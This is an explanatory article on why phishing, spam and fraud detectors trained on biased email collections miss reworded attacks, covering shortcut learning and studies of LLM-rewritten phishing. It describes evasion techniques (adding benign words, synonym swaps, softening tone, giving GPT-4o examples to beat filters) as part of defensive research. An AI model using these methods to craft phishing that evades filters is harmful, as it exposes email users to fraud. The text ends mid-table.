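# Why AI detectors of malware, phishing and fraud miss reworded and rearranged attacks, and how their training data causes it

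## How a detection engine learns and what a blind spot is

A detection engine is software that scores a file, email, phone call or payment and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Email providers use these engines to detect phishing emails, in which the sender poses as someone trustworthy to obtain passwords or money. Antivirus products use them to detect malware (harmful software), and banks use them to detect fraudulent payments. Many engines contain a classifier, a program that derives its rules from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

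A training example contains incidental features as well as the attack itself. A phishing email contains a request for a password, but also a greeting, a tone, a layout and a standard of spelling. If these other features separate harmful from harmless mail in the training examples, the classifier can score well by relying on them and giving the request little weight. An attacker who keeps the request and changes the rest may then get through. Every engine misses some attacks, but a blind spot is a kind of harmful input that the engine reliably scores as harmless.

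### From labelled examples to a score

Training begins with two sets of examples, one harmful and one harmless (the benign class). Software turns each example into features, which are measurable properties such as the presence of a word, the length of a message or a string of characters in a file. A learning algorithm then gives each feature a weight according to how well it separates the two sets. For a new item, the engine adds up the weights of the features it finds, converts the total into a score and compares the score with the threshold, which the operator chooses. Neural networks build their own features and combine them in more complicated ways than a sum, but their rules still come from the examples.

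*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes an early email filter that learned from about 4,000 spam messages (unsolicited commercial email) and 4,000 legitimate ones. The filter counted how often each word occurred in each set and used the counts to estimate the probability that a message containing the word was spam. For each new message, it combined the probabilities of the fifteen words that were furthest from a neutral 0.5, and it treated the message as spam if the result exceeded 0.9. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones.

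The counts also showed that "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. Red text is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the item harmful. A spammer can stop using it and lose very little. One spam message passed Graham's filter because it happened to be full of words from his own correspondence, including the names of programming languages.

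### A filter with four words

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in naive Bayes, a method that Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, called the de facto standard for spam filtering. It is "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. Under that assumption the odds that a message is phishing are the prior odds (the odds before anyone reads the message) multiplied by one ratio for each word. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

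ln(odds of phishing) = ln(prior odds) + the sum of the word weights

weight of a word = ln( P(word | phishing) / P(word | legitimate) )

P(word | phishing) is the share of phishing emails in the training data that contain the word. Odds of *o* to 1 correspond to a score of *o*/(1 + *o*). Take four words with invented frequencies:

| Word | Share of phishing mail | Share of legitimate mail | Weight |
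|---|---|---|---|
| urgent | 30% | 2% | +2.71 |
| verify | 20% | 4% | +1.61 |
| confirm | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| convenience | 2% | 6% | −1.10 |

Let the priors be equal, so that their logarithm is zero. An email that tells the reader to verify an account because the matter is urgent collects 2.71 + 1.61 = 4.32. Those are odds of 75 to 1 and a score of 0.987, well above a threshold of 0.9. A polite version asks the reader to confirm the same account at their convenience. It collects 0 − 1.10, which gives odds of 1 to 3 and a score of 0.25, and it passes. The request is the same in both. (A filter that also counted the absence of "urgent" and "verify" as evidence would put the polite version lower still, at about 0.17.)

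The weight of "urgent" depends on the legitimate messages as well as the phishing ones. Suppose the 1,000 legitimate messages came from a mailing list whose members seldom hurry each other, so only 20 contained the word. Now add 225 genuine messages containing "urgent" from a hospital or a shipping office. The word then occurs in 245 of 1,225 legitimate messages, or 20%, and its weight falls from +2.71 to ln(0.30/0.20) = +0.41, even though the phishing messages haven't changed. Most of the original weight came from the sample of legitimate mail, which is why the choice of email collection matters so much to a phishing detector.

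However, the correction also makes the filter miss the blunt message. If the other words keep their old frequencies, that message now scores 0.88, which is below the threshold, while the polite one stays at 0.25. Broadening the benign class removed misleading evidence of phishing but added no better evidence. If polite phishing messages were added to the phishing class until "convenience" was equally common in both classes, that word's weight would fall to zero and the polite message would score 0.5, the same as a message with no words that favour either class. To catch the polite message, the filter needs a feature tied to the request itself, such as whether the link leads to the organisation the sender claims to represent.

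### Why a lower threshold is no cure

Lowering the threshold until 0.25 counts as phishing would make the four-word filter also flag every message with none of the four words, since such a message scores 0.5. In a real engine, the trade-off between catching more attacks and flagging more harmless messages is less extreme, and judging it requires a few measures.

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, start from the four possible outcomes of a two-class decision. A true positive (TP) is a harmful item that the engine flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless item that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it lets through. The usual measures follow:

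- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the engine flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are harmful.
- MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)), which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 the expected value for coin-tossing.

Lowering the threshold can raise recall, but it also tends to raise the false positive rate, and harmless mail is far more common than phishing. Suppose 1 email in 1,000 is phishing, and an engine has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 emails, it flags 95 of the 100 phishing emails and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. Precision is 95/1,094, or about 9%, which means more than ten false alarms for every phishing email caught. If a lower threshold raises recall to 99% and the false positive rate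 to 5%, the engine catches four more phishing emails but flags 3,996 more legitimate ones, and precision drops to about 2%.

An operator who wanted half of all alarms to be real would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% at the same recall. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that watches networks for break-ins, concluding that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a detector by its error rates without considering how rare attacks are.

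The same fallacy can affect the score itself. The 0.987 figure was calculated with equal priors, as if half of all email were phishing. If only 1 email in 1,000 is phishing, the same words give odds of 75 to 999, or a probability of about 7%. An engine trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless examples has the equal-priors assumption built in unless someone adjusts for it.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is of little help here. The engine above is 99.0% accurate, but an engine that flags nothing would be 99.9% accurate. Chicco and Jurman recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) because it is high only when a classifier does well on both classes. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) also prefer it when a test collection holds a larger share of attacks than real traffic does, since precision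 can then mislead. MCC still depends on the class ratio, so a published value means little without that ratio. By its formula, 95% recall with a 1% false positive rate gives an MCC of 0.94 when the classes are equal and 0.29 when 1 item in 1,000 is harmful.

### Changes that leave the harm in place

The polite email is one instance of a general requirement. If a change to a harmful item preserves the harm, the engine should give the same verdict before and after the change. In symbols, *f*(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*x*)), where *x* is the harmful item, *T* is the change and *f* is the engine's verdict. Ordinary training adjusts the engine's weights to reduce the average error on the collected examples. Each term in that average compares one verdict with one label, and no term compares the verdict on an email with the verdict on its polite rewrite. Training therefore enforces the requirement only where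 the data contains such variation.

The requirement is also not sufficient, because an engine that flags everything meets it. A useful engine must have a low false positive rate too, which means letting through harmless mail written in an urgent tone.

A changed attack may keep only part of its harm. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer will not alter an email so far that it no longer helps to sell the product. Graham drew hope from the same limit. He argued that filters would force spammers to cut the sales pitch to little more than a bland invitation to follow a link, which would reduce responses until spam became unprofitable. This is plausible for advertising but applies poorly to phishing, where a calm note that seems to come from a colleague may persuade at least as well as a threat.

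Four kinds of meaning-preserving change are worth keeping apart. The four-word filter, in its original state, responds to them quite differently:

| Change | Example | Score (0.987 before the change) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "confirm" replaces "verify" | 0.94 |
| Change of tone | "convenience" replaces "urgent" | 0.63 |
| Reordering | the same words in another order | 0.987 |
| Dilution | two harmless words added, each with the weight of "convenience" | 0.89 |

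Paraphrasing a message changes its words but keeps its meaning. The software equivalent is rewriting code to do the same job in a different way. Changing a message's tone replaces its tone cues, the words that signal urgency, authority or friendliness, but keeps the requested action. In the toy filter, changing the tone hurts detection more than paraphrasing does because "urgent" had the largest weight.

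Reordering the words has no effect here because naive Bayes ignores word order. It can affect engines that read words or program instructions as a sequence. However, ignoring order also causes errors. A bank's notice that it never sends urgent requests to verify an account scores 0.987 because it contains both incriminating words.

In dilution, the attacker leaves every suspicious feature in place and adds harmless material until the total score falls. A commercial antivirus product also had this weakness. An engine that scores each part of a message separately and acts on the worst part would resist dilution better, but it could still miss a malicious email that is polite throughout. A fix for one kind of change should not count as a fix for the others.

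### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

Researchers outside security call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In its simplest demonstration, a small neural network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location. At least three rules fitted the training data (shape, location and the number of white pixels), and nothing in the data marked shape as the intended one.

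A medical case they recount is closer to fraud detection. A classifier found pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to help make its predictions. Detectors run the same risk whenever their harmful and harmless training examples come from different sources.

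The standard testing method cannot expose this because developers usually split one collection at random into a training part and a test part, so any accidental pattern is in both. The four-word filter would score well on held-back mail from the two piles it was trained on. To expose the shortcut, developers need test data that differ systematically from the training data, such as the same requests in another tone. Geirhos and colleagues report that simply enlarging a dataset rarely removes shortcut opportunities. For example, "urgent" would be just as rare in ten times as much mail from the same mailing list.

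Security research has been slow to guard against this. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem, at least partly present in 90% of them. They found spurious correlations, their term for the artifacts that create shortcuts, in 20%. The true figure may be higher, because the reviewers often could not tell when a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions. In their example, most of the attacks used to train a network monitor came from one region, so the model may learn to recognize a range of addresses instead of a pattern of attack. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a recent guide to security research, still refers researchers to this list of pitfalls before they design an experiment.

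Some features that accompany attacks are worth keeping in a detector. Arp and colleagues note that a correlation may be spurious in one setting and a valid signal in another, depending on what the system is for. Fraudsters use urgency, for example, because hurried people check less, so a phishing filter that ignored it entirely would lose useful evidence. It is more useful to measure how far detection falls when the urgency is removed and the request remains.

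### What the early spam filters had already shown

Spam researchers measured such losses well before the term "shortcut learning" became common. Dalvi and colleagues treated classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary, in which each change to a message lowers the adversary's score. They distinguished this from ordinary distribution shift, in which the data in use drift away from the training data for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Methods designed for ordinary shift do not account for an adversary whose changes depend on the classifier.

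One of their experiments used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, with a simulated adversary who could change up to 20 words per message. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they were unaltered, all 481 when the adversary added words, and 408 when the adversary swapped words for synonyms. A second version of the filter, which also estimated how likely each message was to be disguised spam, missed 93 with added words and 164 with synonyms. It caught far more of the altered spam, but the conditions were favorable, since each side had full information about the other and the filter correctly assumed the adversary's strategy.

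The word-adding game never settled, even when it ran for many rounds. The filter learned to treat the words the adversary added as signs of spam, so the adversary stopped using them. The filter then learned to treat those words as innocent again. As this cycle repeated, the filter's performance rose and fell.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied dilution on a much larger scale, using 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but sets them to get the labels right instead of counting the words in each class. At the same false positive rate of 10%, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. But an attacker with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam past either one by adding 150 or fewer words typical of legitimate mail. An attacker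 who could send test messages needed only 30 words.

The more accurate filter was also easier to fool when the attacker could test messages, because it gave some words very large weights. Good results on ordinary mail therefore did not show which filter would do better on altered mail.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam when attackers added words, depending on how they chose the words, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After retraining on spam altered in the same ways, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. Retraining made the filters give *x* and *T*(*x*) the same verdict for the particular *T* that the researchers had supplied. This defence relies on a filter's owner retraining faster than spammers can find new words, which Lowd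 and Meek assumed, and hoped, was possible.

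## The email collections used to train phishing detectors

Training a phishing detector requires both legitimate and phishing emails, which are hard to obtain because inboxes are private. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, call the shortage structural because privacy concerns limit both collecting and publishing phishing emails. Researchers therefore keep reusing the few public collections.

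Pajola, Pizzi and colleagues (2025), in *E-PhishGen*, read 100 papers on phishing detection and found that the vast majority relied on the same eight collections. All eight are in English, and all but one consist mostly of mail from before 2010. Four of the best known are:

| Collection | Source of the mail | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | About 150 employees of a US energy company, mostly senior executives | 1997–2002 | Some 500,000 legitimate emails |
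| SpamAssassin | Ordinary mail and spam, published by the makers of a spam filter | Early 2000s | 4,150 legitimate emails, 1,897 spam |
| TREC | Ordinary mail and spam, assembled for spam-filter contests | 2005–2007 | 123,232 emails in one recent version |
| Nazario | Phishing emails published by a security researcher | Released in 2005, with later additions | About 4,500 phishing emails in the original release |

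The Nazario corpus contains no legitimate mail, so anyone who trains a detector on it has to add some from another source, often the Enron corpus. The legitimate emails are then office mail from an energy company around 2000, while the phishing emails were sent to strangers years later, so the two classes differ in more than whether they are phishing.

Researchers still use these two collections together. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) uses both, along with newer phishing emails from Cambridge University and from a honeypot (addresses that exist only to attract attacks). *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) takes all its legitimate emails from Enron and its phishing emails from Nazario and Millersmiles, an online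 archive of phishing emails.

A collection's name does not reliably identify its contents. Eskandarian and colleagues count 517,402 legitimate emails and no phishing emails in their copy of Enron, while one version that Pajola and colleagues tested has 29,569 emails, 13,778 of them labelled phishing. Pajola and colleagues also traced one paper's "publicly available" dataset to a download page that named no source. They learned that the emails came from Enron only from a user's comment there.

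### Differences that have nothing to do with the attack

A detector can separate phishing from legitimate mail by when the emails were written. Kulal and colleagues trained their detectors on legitimate mail from 1997 to mid-2001 and phishing from 2005 to 2014, so any product, company or phrase that appeared after 2001 could occur only in the phishing. Neither of their tests included legitimate mail from the past twenty years. The second test, meant to resemble real use, used later emails but widened the gap, with legitimate mail from 2001 and 2002 and phishing from 2015 to 2024.

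Phishing has also changed. Park and colleagues analysed 2.9 million phishing emails reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, between June 2025 and June 2026, and compared them with Nazario emails from 2015 to 2025. Attackers asked the victim to respond offline, for example by phone, in 6.7% of fake invoices in 2015 and 46.9% in 2025. A detector that learned from older invoices to look for a suspicious link has less evidence to use in these invoices. Some emails contain little text because the attacker has put the story in an attached PDF.

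Mail from a single employer contains words, such as colleagues' names, that would be useless as evidence at any other company. Suppose a colleague's surname appears in 10% of the legitimate training mail and 0.1% of the phishing. The formula for the four-word filter gives the surname a weight of ln(0.001/0.1) = −4.6, enough to cancel "urgent" and "verify" together.

The legitimate and phishing emails also differ in topic. The Enron archive consists largely of messages between colleagues, whereas much phishing imitates notices from banks or online services. Few genuine notices of this kind are available for training, so a detector trained on Enron and phishing emails could plausibly flag real password reminders and miss a fraudulent request that reads like a note from a colleague.

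Formatting can also mislead a detector. SpamAssassin's legitimate mail includes 250 "hard" messages with coloured text, unusual markup and other features typical of spam. These help keep a detector from relying on formatting the way Graham's filter relied on bright red text, but they make up only 6% of the legitimate mail. Headers, the technical lines above a message, can also mislead a detector when the legitimate and phishing emails come from different archives. Enron's headers record the folder in which an employee kept each email, and Nazario's include spam scores. A detector could use these fields to tell the archives apart without considering the message. Pajola and colleagues removed HTML tags (the codes that format a message) because some collections lacked them. This removes one shortcut, but it can also discard real evidence of phishing, such as a link whose visible text conceals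 a different address.

Spelling is a more tempting feature because poor spelling was once a real sign of phishing. Kulal and colleagues cite a detector that looked for grammatical errors and inconsistent language, with a reported accuracy of 97%, but this approach depends on attackers continuing to write badly.

The labels themselves are sometimes wrong for the purpose. Several of these collections were made to test spam filters, and researchers have reused the "spam" label as if it meant phishing. Baselight's *naserabdullahalam phishing email dataset* describes a merged set of about 82,500 emails whose label distinguishes "spam (phishing)" from legitimate mail. Pajola and colleagues reproduce a SpamAssassin email offering a holiday package and a Pentium PC, which recent studies have used to test phishing detectors. Training on many such emails teaches a detector to recognise advertising.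 (The same labels distort the scores of language models tested as detectors.)

### Detectors tested on one another's collections

Pajola and colleagues measured how much of this learning carries over. They trained six kinds of classifier on each of eight datasets, held back 30% of every dataset for testing, and repeated this five times with different random splits. Five used TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a message and the rarer it is across the collection. The sixth was DistilBERT, a small language model that had been trained on general text before the researchers trained it on email.

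They report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1, but the baseline depends on the share of emails that are phishing, *p*. A detector that flags every email has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so its F1, the baseline, is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The table compares some of the DistilBERT results with this baseline, calculated from the published class sizes. CEAS comes from another spam-filter contest, Ling-Spam is built around a linguistics mailing list, and Chataut is a collection published in 2024.

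| Trained on | CEAS | Enron | Ling-Spam | SpamAssassin | TREC | Chataut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEAS | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| TREC | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Chataut | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Nothing (flags every email) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

Each detector is almost perfect on its own collection. On every other collection, the one trained on Chataut scores within 0.01 of the engine that flags every email, which strongly suggests that it flagged nearly every email in them. Four-fifths of the Chataut emails are labelled phishing, so the detector saw relatively little legitimate mail in training. Pajola and colleagues also suspect labelling errors in this collection.

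The word-based classifiers generally transferred less well. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as the four-word filter does, scored 0.98 on CEAS when trained on it, but 0.32 on SpamAssassin and 0.29 on Ling-Spam. Naive Bayes trained on CEAS scored 0.01 on Ling-Spam, meaning it caught almost none of the harmful mail.

Training on several collections helped. When Pajola and colleagues trained on seven datasets and tested on the eighth, a small neural network using TF-IDF scored between 0.89 and 0.98. These scores are probably too high, because Enron and Ling-Spam each appear twice among the eight in slightly different versions, so when one version was left out for testing, the other was still in the training data. DistilBERT was less consistent in this test, falling to 0.46 on SpamAssassin. Broader training also reduced accuracy on familiar mail, with the neural network's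 average falling from 0.98 to 0.92.

For a more modern test, Pajola and colleagues generated new emails with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that can write and classify text. Their software, E-PhishGen, used the LLM to invent companies in the United Kingdom, the United States, Italy and Germany, then five employees for each company, with jobs, projects and hobbies. It then generated five legitimate emails and five phishing emails for each employee, all tailored to that person's work. After failed outputs were removed, the dataset, E-PhishLLM, contained 16,616 emails in English, Italian and German, none of them taken from real people's mail.

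Detectors trained on the older collections, which cover twenty years of public email, did badly on the English part. Those trained on a single collection scored between 0 and 0.73, and none trained on all eight exceeded 0.75. Phishing makes up 52% of these emails, so flagging every email would score 0.69, only slightly below the best of these detectors. LLMs asked to judge the emails without special training did much better, with most scoring at least 0.8.

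The new phishing emails are also more convincing. Thirty people, most with some background in cybersecurity, rated samples from 1 to 5 on how realistic and well written they seemed. E-PhishLLM averaged 3.41, Nazario 2.65, SpamAssassin 1.57 and Enron 1.45. The low scores for the last two are unsurprising if much of their "phishing" is really advertising. However, the ratings don't show that E-PhishLLM resembles the phishing people now receive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the whole dataset from instructions that listed different traits for phishing and legitimate emails. For example, only the phishing instructions asked for a social engineering technique and an impersonated identity. A detector trained on the dataset might learn to recognize traces of those instructions, although Pajola and colleagues avoided this risk in their own experiments by using the dataset only for testing.

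### When only the attackers use a language model

The same model wrote both the phishing and the legitimate emails in E-PhishLLM, so authorship can't reveal the label. Many collections of machine-written phishing may lack this advantage. When researchers add LLM-written phishing to an older dataset, such as the Enron emails, which predate LLMs, a detector can score well by recognising machine-written prose. In use, it will then also flag legitimate emails that people drafted with an LLM.

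*Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks* (2024) describes what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first corpus of AI-generated phishing emails.

 

The arithmetic of the four-word filter explains the mistake. One of the legitimate emails in E-PhishLLM opens with "I hope this message finds you well", a stock phrase of LLM prose. Suppose, with invented figures, that the phrase occurs in 30% of the phishing mail and 0.5% of the legitimate mail. Its weight is then ln(0.30/0.005) = +4.09, and a legitimate email with no other words that affect its score gets 0.98 and is blocked. If the legitimate class also includes enough LLM-drafted mail that 15% of the class contains the phrase, the weight falls to +0.69, and the same email scores 0.67 and passes.

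Detectors based on writing style are particularly vulnerable to rewording. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) reports 96% accuracy for a classifier whose key features included imperative verb count, clause density and first-person pronoun use. Imperatives have some connection to what an email asks the reader to do, but clause density describes how it is written. High accuracy from such features is reassuring only if the legitimate test emails include machine-written ones.

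Eskandarian and colleagues offer some evidence that LLM-written phishing is more similar to legitimate email than older phishing was. They represented each email by its TF-IDF weights and calculated the cosine similarity between legitimate and phishing emails, which is 0 when two emails share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. The paper plots the results without giving averages, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. It also describes the measure as semantic similarity, although the measure compares vocabulary.

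The paper's detection results may also point to more false alarms. Its main detector was 97.6% accurate when trained and tested on the older emails, but 89.6% accurate when tested on the LLM-written set. Precision fell from 97.5% to 82.3%, while recall rose slightly to 98.3%. The paper defines phishing as the positive class, so these figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 2% to about 18%.

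This reading may be wrong, because the paper may have treated legitimate emails as the positive class. The scores also imply that about 46% of the emails were positive, and the 6,242 emails that the paper lists as legitimate in its LLM-generated set are 46% of the 13,692 used in each experiment. If legitimate emails were the positive class, the detector missed 18% of the phishing emails and flagged fewer than 2% of the legitimate ones. The drop in accuracy is the same either way, but the results don't show whether people who use LLMs to write legitimate emails would have more of them flagged. A direct test would have an LLM redraft legitimate emails and compare the false positive rates before and after.

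### Correcting the text before classifying it

Kulal and colleagues tried to fix the problem by cleaning up each email before the classifier reads it, a step called text normalisation, without changing the training collections. Their basic version put everything in lower case, removed numbers and very common words, and replaced links and addresses with standard markers. The fuller version also corrected misspellings and separated words that had run together. They tested both versions with all fifteen combinations of five kinds of classifier and three ways of turning words into numbers.

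The paper's headline result is 94.26% accuracy and an F1 of 84.39% in the later-dated test, from a neural network with full normalisation. The same kind of network with only basic cleaning did slightly better, at 95.37% and 86.64%. The published rates imply that full normalisation caught about 136 more of the 4,491 phishing emails but flagged about 435 more of the 22,458 legitimate ones. Full normalisation raised F1 in nine of the fifteen combinations and lowered it in six, so the paper's statement that it "consistently outperformed" basic cleaning is too strong. All five classifiers that used TF-IDF improved, which makes sense because TF-IDF counts words and treats a misspelled word as a different word.

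The change of dates affected the results far more than the spelling did. On emails from its training period, the fully normalised network had an F1 of 99.49% and flagged about 21 of 24,000 legitimate emails (0.09%). On legitimate emails from the same company that began where the training mail ended, it flagged about 1,240 of 22,458 (5.5%). This may be partly because Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, which changed what its employees wrote about. Such a large rise in false alarms within one company's archive suggests that the detector may be unreliable elsewhere.

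Normalisation was much more successful against deliberate misspelling. Kulal and colleagues used software to alter characters in about 500 phishing emails until a classifier accepted them as legitimate, then cleaned the altered emails and classified them again. In one attack on logistic regression, the classifier caught 67 of the 423 emails it had missed (16%) after basic cleaning, and 406 of 431 (94%) after full cleaning. In another attack, which limited how much the email's overall meaning could change, the share caught rose from 36% with basic cleaning to 56% with full cleaning. The emails were cleaned only after each attack had finished, so the attacking software never had to defeat the spelling corrector, and an attacker who planned for it would probably do better.

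A spelling corrector can turn "ver1fy" back into "verify", but it has nothing to correct in fluent phishing, where an attacker might write "confirm" instead. Kulal and colleagues also tested 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama, Meta's openly available model, and full normalisation had no consistent effect on recall. One classifier's rose from 70% to 85%, another's fell from 93% to 47%, and the neural network's rose from 98% to 100%. The test included no legitimate emails, so a detector could score perfectly by flagging anything unlike Enron's office mail.

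## Phishing emails reworded by language models

A large language model can reword a whole email while keeping its request, as the polite version did in the four-word example. In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects working spam filters. They took 600 phishing emails from the Nazario collection and 600 legitimate messages from newsletters and online discussions, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the phishing emails. The rewrites kept the sender, the recipient and the information requested but removed the pressure and other common warning signs. For a second set of rewrites, the researchers also gave the model three examples they had written to get past detectors. In one, a threat to block an account became a routine notice about an upgrade.

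They tested three existing spam filters (Gmail's, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint) and three classifiers they had trained on other emails from the same collections. One of the classifiers was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest margin it can find. The first three columns of figures give recall on each version of the phishing emails.

| Detector | Original | Reworded | Reworded with examples | Legitimate mail flagged |
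|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 98.2% | 93.2% | 80.5% | 4.5% |
| Proofpoint | 98.7% | 92.3% | 84.2% | 7.0% |
| SpamAssassin | 96.0% | 90.8% | 77.5% | 4.3% |
| Logistic regression | 94.8% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 7.7% |
| SVM | 92.5% | 88.8% | 70.2% | 9.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 94.5% | 86.3% | 69.7% | 6.8% |

These figures are recalculated from the paper's counts because its column labels appear to be mixed up. True positives and false negatives should add up to the 600 phishing emails. In the published table, true positives and false positives add up to 600, and so do true negatives and false negatives. Only the counts labelled true negatives and false negatives change after rewording. The researchers reworded only the phishing emails, so these two counts almost certainly show how many phishing emails each detector caught and missed. On that reading, Gmail missed 11 of the original phishing emails,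 41 of the first rewrites and 117 of the second, so its final recall was 80.5%, not the published 83.04%.

Every detector did worse on the reworded emails, but the size of the drop depended on the kind of email. Afane and colleagues repeated the test with 400 advance-fee frauds, which promise the reader a large sum of money. Gmail missed 4 of the originals, 49 of the first rewrites and 51 of the second, so the examples made almost no difference. Proofpoint missed 1, 27 and 24. The rewrites also put less emphasis on the money, and an advance-fee fraud that hardly mentions money may not persuade many people. Nobody tested the reworded emails on readers, so some of the additional emails that the detectors missed may also have been less harmful than the originals.

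The false positive rates stay the same across all three versions because the researchers did not reword the legitimate mail. They also sent the emails to test accounts themselves, so Gmail and Proofpoint could not use the sending history of the original campaigns. The results are therefore better evidence of how these filters handle text than of how many reworded attacks would reach a real inbox.

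Retraining appeared to recover much of the lost accuracy. Afane and colleagues retrained the three classifiers on 5,000 emails that included LLM-reworded phishing. The SVM improved most, with a reported gain of 12.86% to reach 94.40% accuracy. However, the test contained only LLM-reworded phishing, so a classifier that had only learned to flag LLM-written text would have scored just as well.

### Ten detectors on the same messages

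*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025; latest version August 2026) reports a broader test that includes legitimate messages written by machines. The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey. Chen and colleagues ran ten detectors, as released and without retraining, on public collections of human-written and LLM-written messages. Five of the detectors came from academic papers. Chen and colleagues call the other five industrial, although two appear to be individual programmers' projects. The test does not include Gmail or Proofpoint.

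The main measure is MCC. For comparison, the Gmail counts above give an MCC of 0.94 on the original emails and 0.77 on the second set of rewrites. The table shows results for eight of the ten detectors, and its last two columns cover two ways of rewording the same phishing messages.

| Detector | Human-written | LLM-written | Synonyms replaced | Freely rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
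| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| SpamScanner | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| PiMRef | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| T5-Phishing | 0.08 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.11 |

Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on LLM-written messages than on human-written ones. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written messages, fell from 0.7791 to 0.5276. Only Email Agent scored higher, rising from 0.2174 to 0.2749. Several detectors scored so low on the human-written messages that their scores could not fall much further.

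This comparison does not prove that machine writing caused the drop, because the two groups of messages come from different collections, with different topics, sources and dates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this dataset shift could explain part of the drop. A detector could do equally badly on unfamiliar mail written entirely by people, as Pajola and colleagues found when they tested detectors on one another's collections.

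Chen and colleagues reworded the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways. One procedure mainly replaced words with synonyms, another followed fixed rewriting rules, and the third let an LLM rewrite fairly freely as long as it kept names and similar details consistent. The share of messages caught differed between versions by more than chance would explain (Cochran's Q test, p < 0.001 after correction for the number of tests). Since each version started from the same messages, differences in topic or date cannot account for the result.

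The best detectors did worse when the rewriting was freer. SecureNet's MCC fell from 0.74 on the synonym version to 0.46 on the free version, and that of PhishingV3, the best of the industrial group, fell from 0.66 to 0.45. ScamLLM fell to almost zero, although its developers designed it to recognise malicious requests to a chatbot rather than phishing emails. SpamAssassin rose from 0.23 to 0.42. MCC also depends on the legitimate mail in each test, so the comparison of the 1,600 phishing messages is firmer evidence. A detector's result on one kind of rewording is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle another.

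### Whether tone is what fools the detectors

Chen and colleagues tested parts of a common explanation, that LLMs get phishing past detectors by making it sound calm and friendly. They marked each message for urgency, conversational wording, softened requests and several ways of asking the reader to do something. Their first comparison was between the freely rewritten messages that SecureNet or PhishingV3 missed and those that it caught. Their second used messages from five LLMs that SecureNet had caught, and compared those that PhishingV3 missed with those that it also caught. The table shows how much less common each cue was in the missed messages, in percentage points.

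| Cue | Freely rewritten messages | Messages from five LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 15.3 to 15.7 | 23.3 to 40.8 |
| Login or account | 35.8 to 38.2 | 17.3 to 34.1 |
| Submitting information | 31.5 to 38.7 | 16.8 to 28.1 |

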